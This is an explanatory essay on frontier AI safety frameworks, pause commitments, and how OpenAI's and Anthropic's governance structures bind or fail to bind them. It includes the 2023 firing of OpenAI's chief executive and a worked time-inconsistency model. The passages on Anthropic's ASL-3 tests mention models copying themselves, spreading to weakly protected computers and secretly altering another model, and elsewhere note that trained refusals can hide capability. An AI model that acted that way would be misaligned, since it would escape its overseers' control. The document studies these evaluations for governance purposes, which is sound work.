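# Credible safety commitments by frontier AI companies and the governance that enforces them

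## What safety frameworks promise and why promises to stop are hard to keep

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI company explains how it will assess and reduce catastrophic risks from its most capable models. These risks usually include help with building biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that does AI research by itself. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. By the end of 2025 twelve companies had one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Companies adopted these policies voluntarily, and lawmakers in California and the European Union have since added legal duties. How far a framework binds the company that wrote it becomes pressing when the company has a model it could sell but has promised not to sell yet.

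Safety frameworks rely on thresholds and mitigations. A threshold is a level of model ability or risk, set in advance, that triggers further duties. A mitigation is a measure that lowers risk, such as stronger security, limits on use, monitoring, or withholding the model. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to have specific mitigations in place if a model reaches a given threshold. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) adds a pause commitment, which is a promise to delay release or development if the mitigations are not ready. This is the part that can cost a great deal of money.

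*Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, from the industry's own association, the Frontier Model Forum, described a commitment of this kind as present in every framework when only a handful of companies had one. Of the twelve policies in METR's larger sample, nine had conditions for halting release, eight had conditions for halting development, and all twelve had a provision for revising the policy.

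### One decision, from test to release

The Carnegie paper's central case is a model that might guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. A model reaches the threshold if it can give a malicious person a substantial chance of success, for instance above 10 percent. The person in this example has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise.

The company first has to test the model. The most direct test would require volunteers to produce and release a weapon, so it can't be run. Testers can approximate it with laboratory tasks on a harmless stand-in for the pathogen, but that is slow and expensive. When the Carnegie Endowment published its paper, most testers used easier tests, such as questions about biology and chemistry. A model that fails an easy test would very probably fail the hard one, but passing the easy test is much weaker evidence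 that it would pass the hard one. These tests are therefore better at ruling out danger than at establishing it, and they rule it out only if the testers drew out everything the model can do. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests will look less capable than it is, and better prompts or tools may raise its score later. OpenAI's framework therefore treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on the model's capabilities.

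Next, someone has to judge whether the results show that the model has reached the threshold. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, "may meet" the company's highest threshold for cyberattacks. A company can allow for such doubt by acting when tests put a model near the threshold, but someone must then decide what counts as near.

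The threshold a model reaches determines which safeguards the company must apply. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model at the High level needs safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. In biology, High means meaningfully helping a novice create a known threat, while Critical includes enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. These definitions may change, because OpenAI began rewriting the document in August 2026, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

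In a separate report on thresholds, the Frontier Model Forum treats adequate mitigations as a second threshold that a model must meet after it has crossed the first. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which leaves much room for judgment. xAI set numerical limits. In the extracts that METR collected, xAI would release a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about biology and chemistry and was dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. Anyone who can run the tests can check whether a model meets these limits. But a precise limit can still be undemanding, since a model that was dishonest 49 percent of the time on MASK would pass.

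The company can now release the model, hold it back or stop developing it, and it has a range of options in between. The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in force until February 2026 let the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve interim measures that were faster or simpler but gave the same assurance. Without such measures, Anthropic was to withdraw the model or, where security was the problem, delete its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

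A company also has to decide more than once whether to stop. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues. Two months later OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, internal use and external release. A company may therefore have to make this decision long before it has a product to withhold.

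### Four places where discretion enters

The result of a safety framework depends on its text, but also heavily on who measures, who decides, who may rewrite the text, and who can penalize a breach.

The company does most of the measurement itself. OpenAI promises to bring in outside testers if it decides that a release warrants them and if they are available. It also decides who staffs its own tests. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, which the company disputes.

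Executives usually make these decisions. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, "including accepting any residual risks". A committee of the board provides oversight. Microsoft leaves the final decision to executive officers, and Cohere leaves it to its chief scientist. Naver, a South Korean company, is unusual in leaving it to the board or the board's risk committee. A chief executive who weighs the risk of a release, even in good faith, also answers for the revenue from it.

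Who can amend a safety framework matters as much as who applies it. The version of Anthropic's policy that METR examined required the board to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. At OpenAI, a proposed change goes through the same procedure as a release, so the person who can decide to release a model can also change the rule that would require holding it back.

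The companies' accountability provisions deal mostly with disclosure, internal reporting and outside review, rather than penalties for a breach. OpenAI promises "appropriate and proportional corrective action" where it substantiates a violation, which leaves the company to decide its own punishment. The law now covers some of what the companies promise. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices align with Californian and European rules. The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for its approach, including internal practices that go beyond what the law requires, and for those practices outsiders have to rely more on the company's word.

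### Time inconsistency

A promise can be worth making today but not worth keeping when it falls due. Economists call this time inconsistency, and the standard treatment is Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). One of its examples is a flood plain. Suppose it is best that nobody builds there, but once houses are built, it is best to protect them with costly dams and levees. The government announces that it will build no levees. People would stay away if they believed this, but they can work out that the government will protect the houses once they are there. Unless a law forbids it, people build on the flood plain, and the government then builds the levees.

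The two-period version of the argument makes the mistake exact. Let S be social welfare, π₁ and π₂ the government's policies in the two periods, and x₁ and x₂ what people do. People look ahead, so x₁ depends partly on the π₂ they expect. A government that waits until the second period to choose π₂ takes x₁ as given and solves

∂S/∂x₂ · ∂x₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0.

The best plan, seen from the start, adds a term to the left-hand side for the effect of π₂ on what people did earlier:

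∂x₁/∂π₂ · [∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂x₂/∂x₁].

The two solutions agree only if this extra term is zero, which means either that expectations of later policy did not affect earlier behaviour or that the effect made no difference to welfare. Otherwise they differ, because choosing the best action at each moment ignores the effect that expecting that choice has already had. This can happen even when a government is competent and well-meaning, and Kydland and Prescott were explicit that their argument against discretion did not depend on policymakers being "stupid or evil".

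In an invented example, an AI company has promised to pause if a model reaches a threshold before the mitigations are ready, and this has now happened. If the company pauses, it would lose 30 in profit but avoid 8 in harm that it would otherwise bear itself. It would lose 5 in reputation if it broke the promise.

| | Pause | Break the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Lost profit | −30 | 0 |
| Harm to itself avoided | +8 | 0 |
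| Lost reputation | 0 | −5 |
| Total for the company | −22 | −5 |

The company does better by 17 if it breaks the promise. Suppose the pause would also spare other people harm of 100. The pause would then prevent total harm of 108 at a cost of 30, so society as a whole would be much better off with it. But the company doesn't count the harm to other people in its own calculation, so it still breaks the promise.

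The company could still have had a reason to make the promise. Suppose that being believed was worth 10 to it, in recruits, customers and the patience of legislators, and that it put the chance of ever having to pause at one in four. The expected loss from keeping the promise was then a quarter of 22, or 5.5, so the promise was worth 4.5 when the company made it. When the promise falls due, the company already has the 10, so it compares only the −22 from keeping the promise with the −5 from breaking it. Recruits and legislators can work this out in advance, and if they do, they will not believe the promise and the company will not gain the 10.

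The company in the example has two problems. The first is the one Kydland and Prescott describe, in which a government that wants what society wants still makes choices that leave society worse off. The second is that the company does not count most of the harm, which falls on outsiders. A company that cared a good deal about outsiders would have less reason to break its word, which is one reason to look at who runs it and whose interests they serve.

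### Ways to bind a promise

If nobody believes a promise because its maker is free to break it, the maker can gain by giving up some of that freedom. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) describes a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants to persuade the seller that he will pay no more than $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more. Paying $19,000 would now gain him $1,000 and lose him $5,000, so the seller has reason to believe his refusal. Schelling found the same logic in company law. Textbooks list the "right" to be sued among a corporation's privileges. This right helps a company borrow money, because lenders are willing to deal with a company they can take to court.

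The direct way to bind the AI company is therefore to raise the cost of breach. Its reputation already puts 5 at stake. An added penalty F, which falls on the company with probability q, reverses the choice only if

5 + qF > 22, or qF > 17.

To make the company pause, a penalty that is sure to be imposed must exceed 17. If the authorities impose it only half the time, it must exceed 34, and if they impose it one time in ten, 170. Liability would also make the company pause, without any promise, if the company expected to pay for more than 17 of the 100 in harm that a release would cause to others. But a company can pay only what it has. Schelling's example was a contractor without the assets to cover damages, and a catastrophe could leave an AI company in that position.

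Making a breach more visible raises q, the chance of a penalty. If q rose from one half to nine tenths, the necessary fine would fall from 34 to about 19. Visibility also helps create the reputational loss, because, as Schelling pointed out, one can pledge a reputation only if both the commitment and the outcome become public. Many promises fail this test. No one can check whether a country has kept an agreement to stimulate exports "as much as possible", and the parties may have to settle for an arbitrary figure that they can observe. A promise to reduce risk "sufficiently" has the same weakness. Schelling also suggested breaking a large promise into small ones, so that each side can test the other's good faith with little at stake. A company that publishes every test on schedule gives outsiders some evidence of how it will behave when the stakes are higher, though skipping a publication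 date would be far less tempting than a profit of 30.

The remaining way is to give the decision to someone who does not bear the lost profit. For that person, pausing is worth +8 and breaking the promise −5, so no fine is needed. Someone who feels a fraction w of the lost profit of 30 will pause if −30w + 8 > −5, or when w is below about 0.43. So a decision-maker with some stake in the company might still keep the promise, but one whose wealth is mostly in its shares probably would not.

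This works only if the company cannot take the decision back. Schelling saw the same flaw in his own example, where the seller could offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. Anyone who can amend a safety framework, or replace the people who apply it, can likewise release the company from its commitment. Kydland and Prescott proposed making rules simple enough that any departure is obvious, and slow to change except in emergencies. They suggested that new monetary and fiscal rules might take effect only after two years. In the version METR examined, Anthropic's clause on amendments required the company to publish a new text before it took effect, but set no waiting period.

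### When the rule turns out to be wrong

Before 1977, discretion seemed to many economists at least as good as any rule, because a policymaker with discretion could always adopt the policy a good rule would have required and drop it when it stopped being good (Fischer 1988). Time inconsistency weakened that argument but didn't refute it, because a rule still binds policymakers to a decision based on what people knew when they wrote it.

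This is a serious worry for AI. The Carnegie paper, which favours if-then commitments, concedes that many of today's tests and mitigations could look ill-conceived in a year or two, and that dangers nobody has yet thought of may matter more than those on the current lists. In the invented example, a pause costs 30, and after a false alarm it prevents nothing. A real alarm puts 108 of harm at stake, 100 of it to others, so pausing at every alarm is worthwhile for society as long as more than about 28 percent of alarms are real. But if the harm to others were 20, a pause would cost 30 to avoid 28 even when the alarm was real, and a company that kept its promise would do more harm than good. The case for a binding rule therefore depends on the size of the harm, which the people who write the rule have to guess.

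A rule that was sensible when written can also become unsuitable as circumstances change. The Frontier Model Forum contrasts two baselines for acceptable risk. A company can hold to a fixed standard, such as the one from 2023, which is consistent but may put it at a disadvantage if rivals proceed with weaker safeguards. Or it can count only marginal risk, the risk its model adds to what other developers' models already pose, but many small additions may then add up to a large increase in risk.

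For early, voluntary commitments, the Carnegie paper proposes an escape clause that frees a company from its promise if a developer that does not follow similar rules is close to building a more capable model. The exception is reasonable, but it restores the discretion that the rule had removed. Someone at the company must judge how close the rival is, and 30 in profit depends on that judgment.

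## 2015 to 2023: Company structures meant to limit investors' power

People who don't profit from a release have less reason to break a promise to hold it back. OpenAI and Anthropic both based their company structures partly on this idea, and began doing so before either had a written safety framework. OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015, and Anthropic wrote an early version of its trust into its investment documents in 2021. Both departed from the standard American company, whose directors answer to shareholders.

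### What directors owe, and to whom

Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware, so its law usually governs their directors. Directors owe duties of care and loyalty, which roughly means they must inform themselves before deciding and must not put their own interests first. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, explains that directors of an ordinary corporation owe these duties to the shareholders, who enforce them by voting and suing. Lawyers have long disputed whether the duties require directors to maximize profit. Either way, directors have considerable freedom, because under the business judgment rule courts do not second-guess decisions made with care and without a conflict of interest. A board could delay a risky product and defend the delay as good for the company in the long run.

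But nearly all the pressure on a board favors stockholders. Companies often pay directors in stock, and *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic's account of its own structure, points out that only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them. People whom a dangerous model might harm have none of these powers.

Delaware law requires the board of a public benefit corporation (PBC) to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. Anthropic is a PBC, and the benefit it names is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity gains from it in the long run. If its directors held back a profitable model because they thought it dangerous, a shareholder would find it hard to argue that they had been disloyal.

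The same freedom protects directors who decide to release the model. The law sets no weights for the balance, and the business judgment rule covers whatever balance the directors strike. Only shareholders who own at least 2 percent of the shares, or $2 million worth, can sue to enforce the public purpose. A shareholder who sued over a reckless release would in effect be complaining that the company had put too much weight on shareholders' profits. If the invented company were a PBC, its directors could lawfully pause, losing 30 and sparing other people harm of 100, or carry on.

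In explaining why it wanted more than PBC status, Anthropic conceded that the status permitted its directors to consider the public but did not make them accountable to the public or give them a reason to use the permission. According to *Amoral Drift*, some scholars go further and call the form nearly redundant, because the business judgment rule already protects directors of ordinary companies who consider other people's interests.

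### OpenAI's nonprofit control and capped profits

OpenAI had no shareholders at first. Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and others founded it as a charity that would develop AI for the benefit of humanity without needing to make money. Its directors owed their duties to that purpose and chose their own successors. Under Delaware law, a charity's other directors or the state attorney general can sue directors who neglect its purpose, but donors can't. The attorneys general used their position when OpenAI converted its business into a public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2025.

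In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared OpenAI's values, took safety seriously and came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. Such a promise would be very odd in an ordinary company. OpenAI used AGI to mean AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Not For Private Gain, a later campaign against OpenAI's restructuring plans, listed this "stop-and-assist" commitment among the safeguards that the plans put in doubt.

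The promise was meant for a race in which two developers neglect safety because each wants to finish first. Under the Charter, a careful rival's progress would oblige OpenAI to stop competing, whereas the escape clause that the Carnegie Endowment later proposed would free a company from its promise if a careless rival made progress. Somebody would have to judge how close the rival was and whether it was careful enough. Unless OpenAI had agreed to an outside judge, it would have made that decision itself, despite its interest in continuing to compete.

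Donations soon proved too small for OpenAI's plans. In 2019, to take $1 billion from Microsoft, the board moved the business and its employees into a new for-profit subsidiary (Fried and Reiter 2026, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*). Microsoft came to own 49 percent of the subsidiary and committed up to $13 billion, but the nonprofit's directors kept control. According to *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (Weiss 2026), OpenAI differed from a conventional startup in that its nonprofit parent had undisputed control, investors' and employees' earnings were capped, and its legal framework required managers to put safety before profit. OpenAI told investors that it would be wise to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

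Under the cap, an investor received its share of the profits up to a fixed multiple of its investment, which could be as high as 100, and the nonprofit received the rest. At the highest multiple, someone who invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion. *Amoral Drift* calculates that the same multiple would have set a limit of $1.3 trillion on Microsoft's $13 billion investment. OpenAI would therefore have had to become one of the largest companies in the world before the cap cost Microsoft anything. Below the cap, an investor gained from every extra dollar of profit just as an ordinary shareholder would. The cap might eventually have moved an enormous sum from investors to the nonprofit, but until then it did little to weaken investors' financial interest in the next release.

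The rules about the directors mattered more. OpenAI allowed only a minority of them to have any financial interest in the business, and Fried and Reiter find that the directors apparently owned little or no equity. Fried and Reiter also found no duty that would have stopped the directors from harming investors for the sake of the mission. When a company loses profit by holding a model back, directors in this position lose almost no money of their own. But the employees who built the models owned equity, and so did Microsoft, which supplied the computing power.

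### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, chose a different arrangement. It has ordinary investors, whose interests its board must consider, but a trust with no financial stake has a growing say over who sits on that board. Anthropic published the details in September 2023, the same month as its first safety framework.

The trust holds a special class of shares called Class T. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design the arrangement as the company's outside lawyers, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that these shares carry a very small financial claim. The shares are valuable because they give the trust the right to elect and remove directors, at first one of five, then two, and finally a majority of three. According to *Amoral Drift*, the trust would gain the third seat on 24 May 2027 or eight months after Anthropic had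 raised a total of $6 billion, whichever came first. Anthropic seems to have passed $6 billion by the first half of 2024, so the trust was due to gain the right to elect a majority in 2025 at the latest. Investors would elect one of the other two directors, and holders of common stock, mostly founders and employees, would elect the other.

Anthropic said it phased the power in because it wanted time to correct an experimental design and because it thought outside checks would matter more as the company's effects on society grew. By that reasoning, a company needs the check most when its models are most powerful, which is also when withholding a model would cost the most.

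Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. They included Jason Matheny, who ran the RAND Corporation, and Paul Christiano, who had founded the Alignment Research Center. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. Two of the first five had left and not been replaced when *Amoral Drift* was published. The paper expresses concern about the short terms and early departures, because research on foundation-owned companies suggests that these companies flourish when the foundation's leaders think of themselves as owners.

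The trustees choose directors but cannot order the company to withhold a model. They can affect a particular release only through the board, either because they have already picked directors who would stop it or because the directors fear that the trustees will replace them. The directors must still balance the public's interests against the shareholders'. Trustees can also ask for information, and they receive advance notice of certain major decisions. Anthropic expected the trust to ensure that the company's leaders had reason to test models carefully for catastrophic risks and did not put being first to market above everything else, but it did not expect the trustees to intervene in everyday business.

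Only the company and its shareholders have an obvious way to make the trustees do their job. An ordinary trust has beneficiaries who can go to court, but this one serves a purpose instead of beneficiaries. Morley and colleagues write that the company can enforce the trust's terms, as can groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. *Amoral Drift* calls this curious for a body meant to restrain the pursuit of profit. Shareholders might well sue trustees for damaging the company, but they would be unlikely to sue over a decision that was dangerous and lucrative.

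A large enough supermajority of stockholders can also change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Otherwise, most changes need the trustees' agreement, together with that of the stockholders or, until the trust gains its majority, the board. Anthropic called the supermajority power a "failsafe" and raised the required supermajority as the trust's power grew. Fried and Reiter call it a "kill switch". This power gives the trust the same weakness as the bet made by Schelling's house buyer.

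Anthropic's announcement did not say how large the supermajority had to be. An automatically checked entry in Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* gives 75 percent of certain voting shares as one of two routes available before November 2025, but this is weak evidence for an important number. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that stockholders might be able to override the trustees. The strength of this objection depends on the threshold and on who holds the votes. After the company's listing in November 2026, the founders held 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters. Anthropic had a fair reason for some such provision, since few people get a new kind of institution right at the first attempt. But stockholders could also use a failsafe against bad trustees to override good trustees whose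 decisions cost them money.

### OpenAI's board fires its chief executive

Two months after Anthropic described its trust, OpenAI's directors used their strongest power and fired Altman, the chief executive. The board had six members: Altman; Brockman, the chair; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three people from outside the company, Helen Toner, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley. On 17 November 2023, Sutskever and the three outside directors told Altman on a video call, without Brockman, that they were removing him as chief executive and as a director. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board, which had made it harder for them to do their job. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive, and Brockman resigned in protest. Microsoft learned of the firing only moments before it happened.

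OpenAI's directors did not need Microsoft's consent to fire Altman. No investor could vote them out, and their duty was to the nonprofit's mission. Altman's return showed that legal control alone is not enough to run an AI company.

About 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees, or 91 percent, signed a letter threatening to leave, according to Altiorem's *AI corporate governance and Ben & Jerry's risk*, a summary of Fried and Reiter's paper. Many of them stood to lose a lot of money. OpenAI had been arranging for employees to sell some of their shares to outside investors, but after the board fired Altman, investors began to pull out of such deals and considered valuing the company's equity at zero. A sale to the investment firm Thrive Capital closed the following February at a valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. Ignoring dilution, shares worth $1 million at the old valuation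 would have risen to nearly $2.8 million. The signatures don't show how many people signed for the money, out of loyalty to Altman, or because they thought the board had behaved badly.

Microsoft made the threat credible by promising a job to every OpenAI employee. Had they all accepted, Microsoft would have come close to buying OpenAI without paying its shareholders, as the law professor Roberto Tallarita observed in an article that Matteo Gatti's review for Jotwell (2024) discusses. Microsoft publicly reaffirmed its commitment to OpenAI and to Murati while privately pressing for Altman's return. It also had leverage because OpenAI relied on its servers. Months before the crisis, Altman had told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed without them.

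According to Digital Planet's *OpenAI is a nonprofit-corporate hybrid*, board member Sutskever first defended the firing as necessary to protect the mission, then said he deeply regretted his part in it and signed the employees' letter. Altman returned as chief executive after four days and later regained his board seat. Most of the directors who had removed him left.

The invented example can show why directors without shares gave way. A director who feels none of the lost profit prefers to pause, by +8 to −5. Now suppose that the pause would also drive away most of the staff, and that the director puts the resulting damage to the mission at L. The director will then pause only if

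8 − L > −5, or L < 13.

If the damage is greater than 13, even a director who cares only about the mission will give way. OpenAI's nonprofit directors had no stake in the profits, but they depended on people who did. If the board had insisted on its rights, it might have kept legal control of a company with hardly any staff, while its former employees built the same models at Microsoft, where the board had no say.

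Altman's firing did not, however, test whether the board could stop a dangerous model. An independent review later attributed it to a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Eldar and Ørberg (2026), in *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise*, instead write that the board objected to Altman's focus on growth and commercialization, and Fried and Reiter think worries about safety probably played some part. Toner said afterwards that the board had wanted to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission.

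These explanations overlap. Directors who can't rely on what the chief executive tells them can't judge whether a release is safe, and the board reportedly learned of ChatGPT's release only after it happened. Still, the review's finding rules out reading the crisis as investors overruling a board's safety decision. Employees might not have revolted if the board had kept Altman and delayed a single model for reasons it could explain, though they might have if a long delay had threatened the value of their shares. Whatever the board's motive, the crisis shows that a company's staff and its main supplier together could reverse a decision that the directors had the legal right to make.

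### Amoral drift and better boards

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for a public company's gradual loss of its social commitments under market pressure. Suppose a company has a million shareholders who own one share each, and a bidder offers them $10 a share more than the market price because he plans to raise profits by polluting. Each shareholder would give up $1,000 to prevent the pollution if the decision were hers alone. But her one share hardly affects the outcome, so she feels only a millionth of the responsibility and would give up only a tenth of a cent. She sells for the extra $10, and so does everyone else. Managers who want to keep their jobs can anticipate this, so they start polluting before a bidder appears.

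OpenAI had no dispersed public shareholders in 2023, and no one could have taken it over with a bid. Tallarita still applied the idea to OpenAI in the Harvard Business Review that December, because he thought the profit motive would influence the company in other ways. He argued that the investors who had put billions into OpenAI had no reason to insist on profit limits without loopholes. Even if the limits had none, a rival could hire the staff and use their knowledge without any limits. A company that bound itself would also raise less money than competitors that left investors some hope of larger profits, so capital would go to the companies with the weakest commitments. Tallarita wrote that a company serious about its social purpose "must constrain the power of both investors and executives", a passage quoted in Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023).

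*Amoral Drift* revises this argument by shifting attention from investors to employees and suppliers. It argues that OpenAI and Anthropic went to great trouble to weaken shareholders, then gave shares to the people they most needed to keep. The chapter calls these people "superstakeholders" because they profit from growth like any investor and can also cripple the company by leaving. The events of November 2023 fit this account well, though the chapter acknowledges that it can only speculate about what happened inside OpenAI.

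One remedy the paper considers is to pay employees partly in shares that depend on meeting safety goals. Whoever measured safety would then control a great deal of pay, so the paper suggests an outside referee such as Anthropic's trust. But performance shares usually pay out after three years, and the harm from research may take much longer to appear. Paying employees in cash would avoid the problem, but startups lack the cash and would have to borrow it. The paper argues that there are probably too few lenders who would accept a low return for the sake of the mission.

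Other critics put more of the blame on OpenAI's particular board. INSEAD Knowledge, the business school's magazine, called the board "set up to fail", partly because its independent directors had signed up to oversee a simple nonprofit and ended up responsible for a business inside one. Fan and Nguyen likewise attribute the board's friction to OpenAI's pairing of a nonprofit with a for-profit company. Fortune (2023) quoted Laurie Yoler, an experienced director, as saying that companies do better with larger boards and a broad mix of experience. Tallarita himself wanted AI companies to appoint directors with differing viewpoints and reward them for their time.

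A better board might well have avoided some of what went wrong by finding out how the staff would react, preparing Microsoft, and giving the public a fuller explanation than a lack of candour. But it would still have needed Microsoft's servers, and its researchers could still have found other jobs within days. Better directors can choose their disputes more carefully and explain their decisions better, but this helps less when a decision would cost the staff millions than when the staff can be persuaded.

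Eldar and Ørberg present the most hopeful evidence. Nonprofit foundations control several successful European companies, including Novo Nordisk, Carlsberg and Rolex. In most of these cases the foundation gives away the money the company makes, so its mission seldom conflicts with the company's profits. The Norwegian foundation Det Norske Veritas is a closer parallel to OpenAI. It controls a company that certifies ships and energy equipment, and the company's purpose is to set high safety standards where regulation is weak. Eldar and Ørberg conclude that a nonprofit's board should be independent of anyone who has invested in its business, and that founders and donors who have not invested should be less of a legal concern.

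OpenAI's directors had much of this independence in 2023, at least on paper, but it did not protect them. Det Norske Veritas has an advantage that is harder to copy, because its foundation holds all the votes and puts the company's earnings back into research and safety, and the company does not have to raise billions from outsiders to keep up with competitors. The European cases show that a mission-minded owner can control a profitable company for a long time, but they are much weaker evidence about a company that needs large new investments every year or two.

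Fried and Reiter worry instead that such boards may do too much. They call people who choose their own successors and can override investors "self-appointed mission guardians", and they know of only three companies that have had them. The third is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that would protect the brand's social mission. In July 2021 the board announced that it would not renew the licence of its Israeli partner. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, American states sold Unilever's securities, and in 2022 Unilever gave the partner everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently. The board's decision had harmed investors and led to the opposite of what the board wanted.

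Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI, where firing Altman nearly destroyed the company and some of its most safety-minded researchers eventually left to start possible competitors. Two cases are limited evidence, and Fried had been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes they discuss. The comparison is also weaker if the board fired Altman because it didn't trust him, since the directors would then not have been putting their views on safety ahead of investors' interests. Still, any board that can stop an AI company might do so for a bad reason, and Anthropic's failsafe is one way to address that risk.

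Fried and Reiter also doubt that guardians at one or two companies would do society much good even if they always chose well. They argue that if a guarded company gave up a profitable opportunity for the sake of its mission, its unguarded competitors would rush to take it.

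## 2023 to 2024: The first written commitments to pause

When a careful company gives up an opportunity, competitors are less likely to take it if they have promised to give it up too. Anthropic (2023) published the first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on 19 September 2023 and wanted every frontier developer to adopt something like it. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government, Anthropic called its commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable feature. METR, then called ARC Evals, had proposed the idea and helped Anthropic write the text, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*. By the end of May 2024, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also had frameworks, and sixteen companies had promised to publish one.

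### Anthropic's safety levels

Anthropic modeled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on the biosafety levels used by laboratories that handle dangerous germs, with stricter precautions at each level. A chess program was at ASL-1 and needed no safeguards. Claude 2, Anthropic's best model at the time, was at ASL-2. It sometimes gave dangerous information that was hard to find elsewhere, but too unreliably to be of much use. An ASL-3 model would substantially raise the risk of a catastrophe, which Anthropic defined as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic promised to pause training, delay release, or both if it became able to build stronger models before it could apply the safeguards for their level.

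Anthropic had not yet defined ASL-4. It promised to do so, and to include tests, before it trained an ASL-3 model, and to define ASL-5 before it trained an ASL-4 model, so that there would always be a rule for the next model. Biosafety levels cover germs that already exist, but nobody had built anything like an ASL-4 model, and Anthropic compared defining the levels to building an airplane while flying it. It initially guessed that ASL-4 would require outside audits, because a company with such a model could do so much harm to others.

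The drawback of waiting was that little money depends on a rule's wording when a company writes it early. Anthropic would be writing the ASL-4 rules when it was almost ready to train an ASL-3 model, and by then it would have a much better idea of what strict rules might cost.

### What ASL-3 required

A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe, compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. An ability counted even if it took further work to bring out, as long as that work cost less than 1 percent of the original training. Anthropic assessed what a model could do regardless of whether it refused dangerous requests, because a thief could cheaply remove those refusals.

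Anthropic set a numerical threshold for self-copying, which a model reached by passing at least half the tasks, or three of the five samples. The tasks, each of which would take an expert roughly two to eight hours, included writing a program that spreads to badly protected computers and secretly altering another language model's behaviour. The model had ten attempts at each task, with a budget of about $1,000 per attempt, and passed if it succeeded once. A model with a 10 percent chance of success on each attempt would therefore have a 65 percent chance of passing a given task (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Anthropic had no numerical threshold for weapons. It was still working out those tests with biosecurity experts, so someone would have to decide what "substantially" meant.

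A model could also become dangerous between two rounds of testing. Anthropic planned to test whenever effective compute, the computing power used in training adjusted for better methods, had grown fourfold, and every three months to catch other improvements. The tests were meant to trigger at a sixth of the effective compute that worried the company. If a test triggered at an effective compute of 1 and the danger began at 6, a model that just missed the trigger would reach about 4 by the next test and could still grow by half before it became dangerous.

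If a test triggered before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic had to pause training and work out how dangerous the model was. If the model really was close to ASL-3, training could not resume until the security measures were in place. If it had already passed ASL-3, Anthropic would lock down the weights and executives would meet to decide whether to delete them. But if the company concluded that the test had been too cautious, it would write new tests and resume training once the board had approved the change to the policy.

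Anthropic had to have some ASL-3 safeguards in place before it trained such a model. It had to protect the weights well enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal them and a hostile state could do so only at significant expense. It also had to limit knowledge of its training methods to people who needed it, and finish defining ASL-4.

Other safeguards had to be in place before anyone, including Anthropic's own staff, used the model. Leading experts had to try for at least many dozens of hours on each topic to get seriously dangerous help from the model, and fail. Anthropic had to monitor automatically for misuse and keep records of use for at least 30 days. When someone found a way around the safeguards, Anthropic had to fix it promptly, for example within half the time a catastrophe would take to happen. In limited cases, a small group of vetted users, such as cancer researchers,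 could use abilities that were too dangerous for the public.

Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, during which customers would keep the models they already had. The invented company from earlier would keep its promise even without the threat of a fine if such planning cut the profit it lost in a pause from 30 to less than 13.

The board's main power was to approve or reject any change to the policy, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. It also received the test results and a quarterly report from the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who was in charge of carrying out the policy and had to point out any failings. The policy did not require the board to approve each new model.

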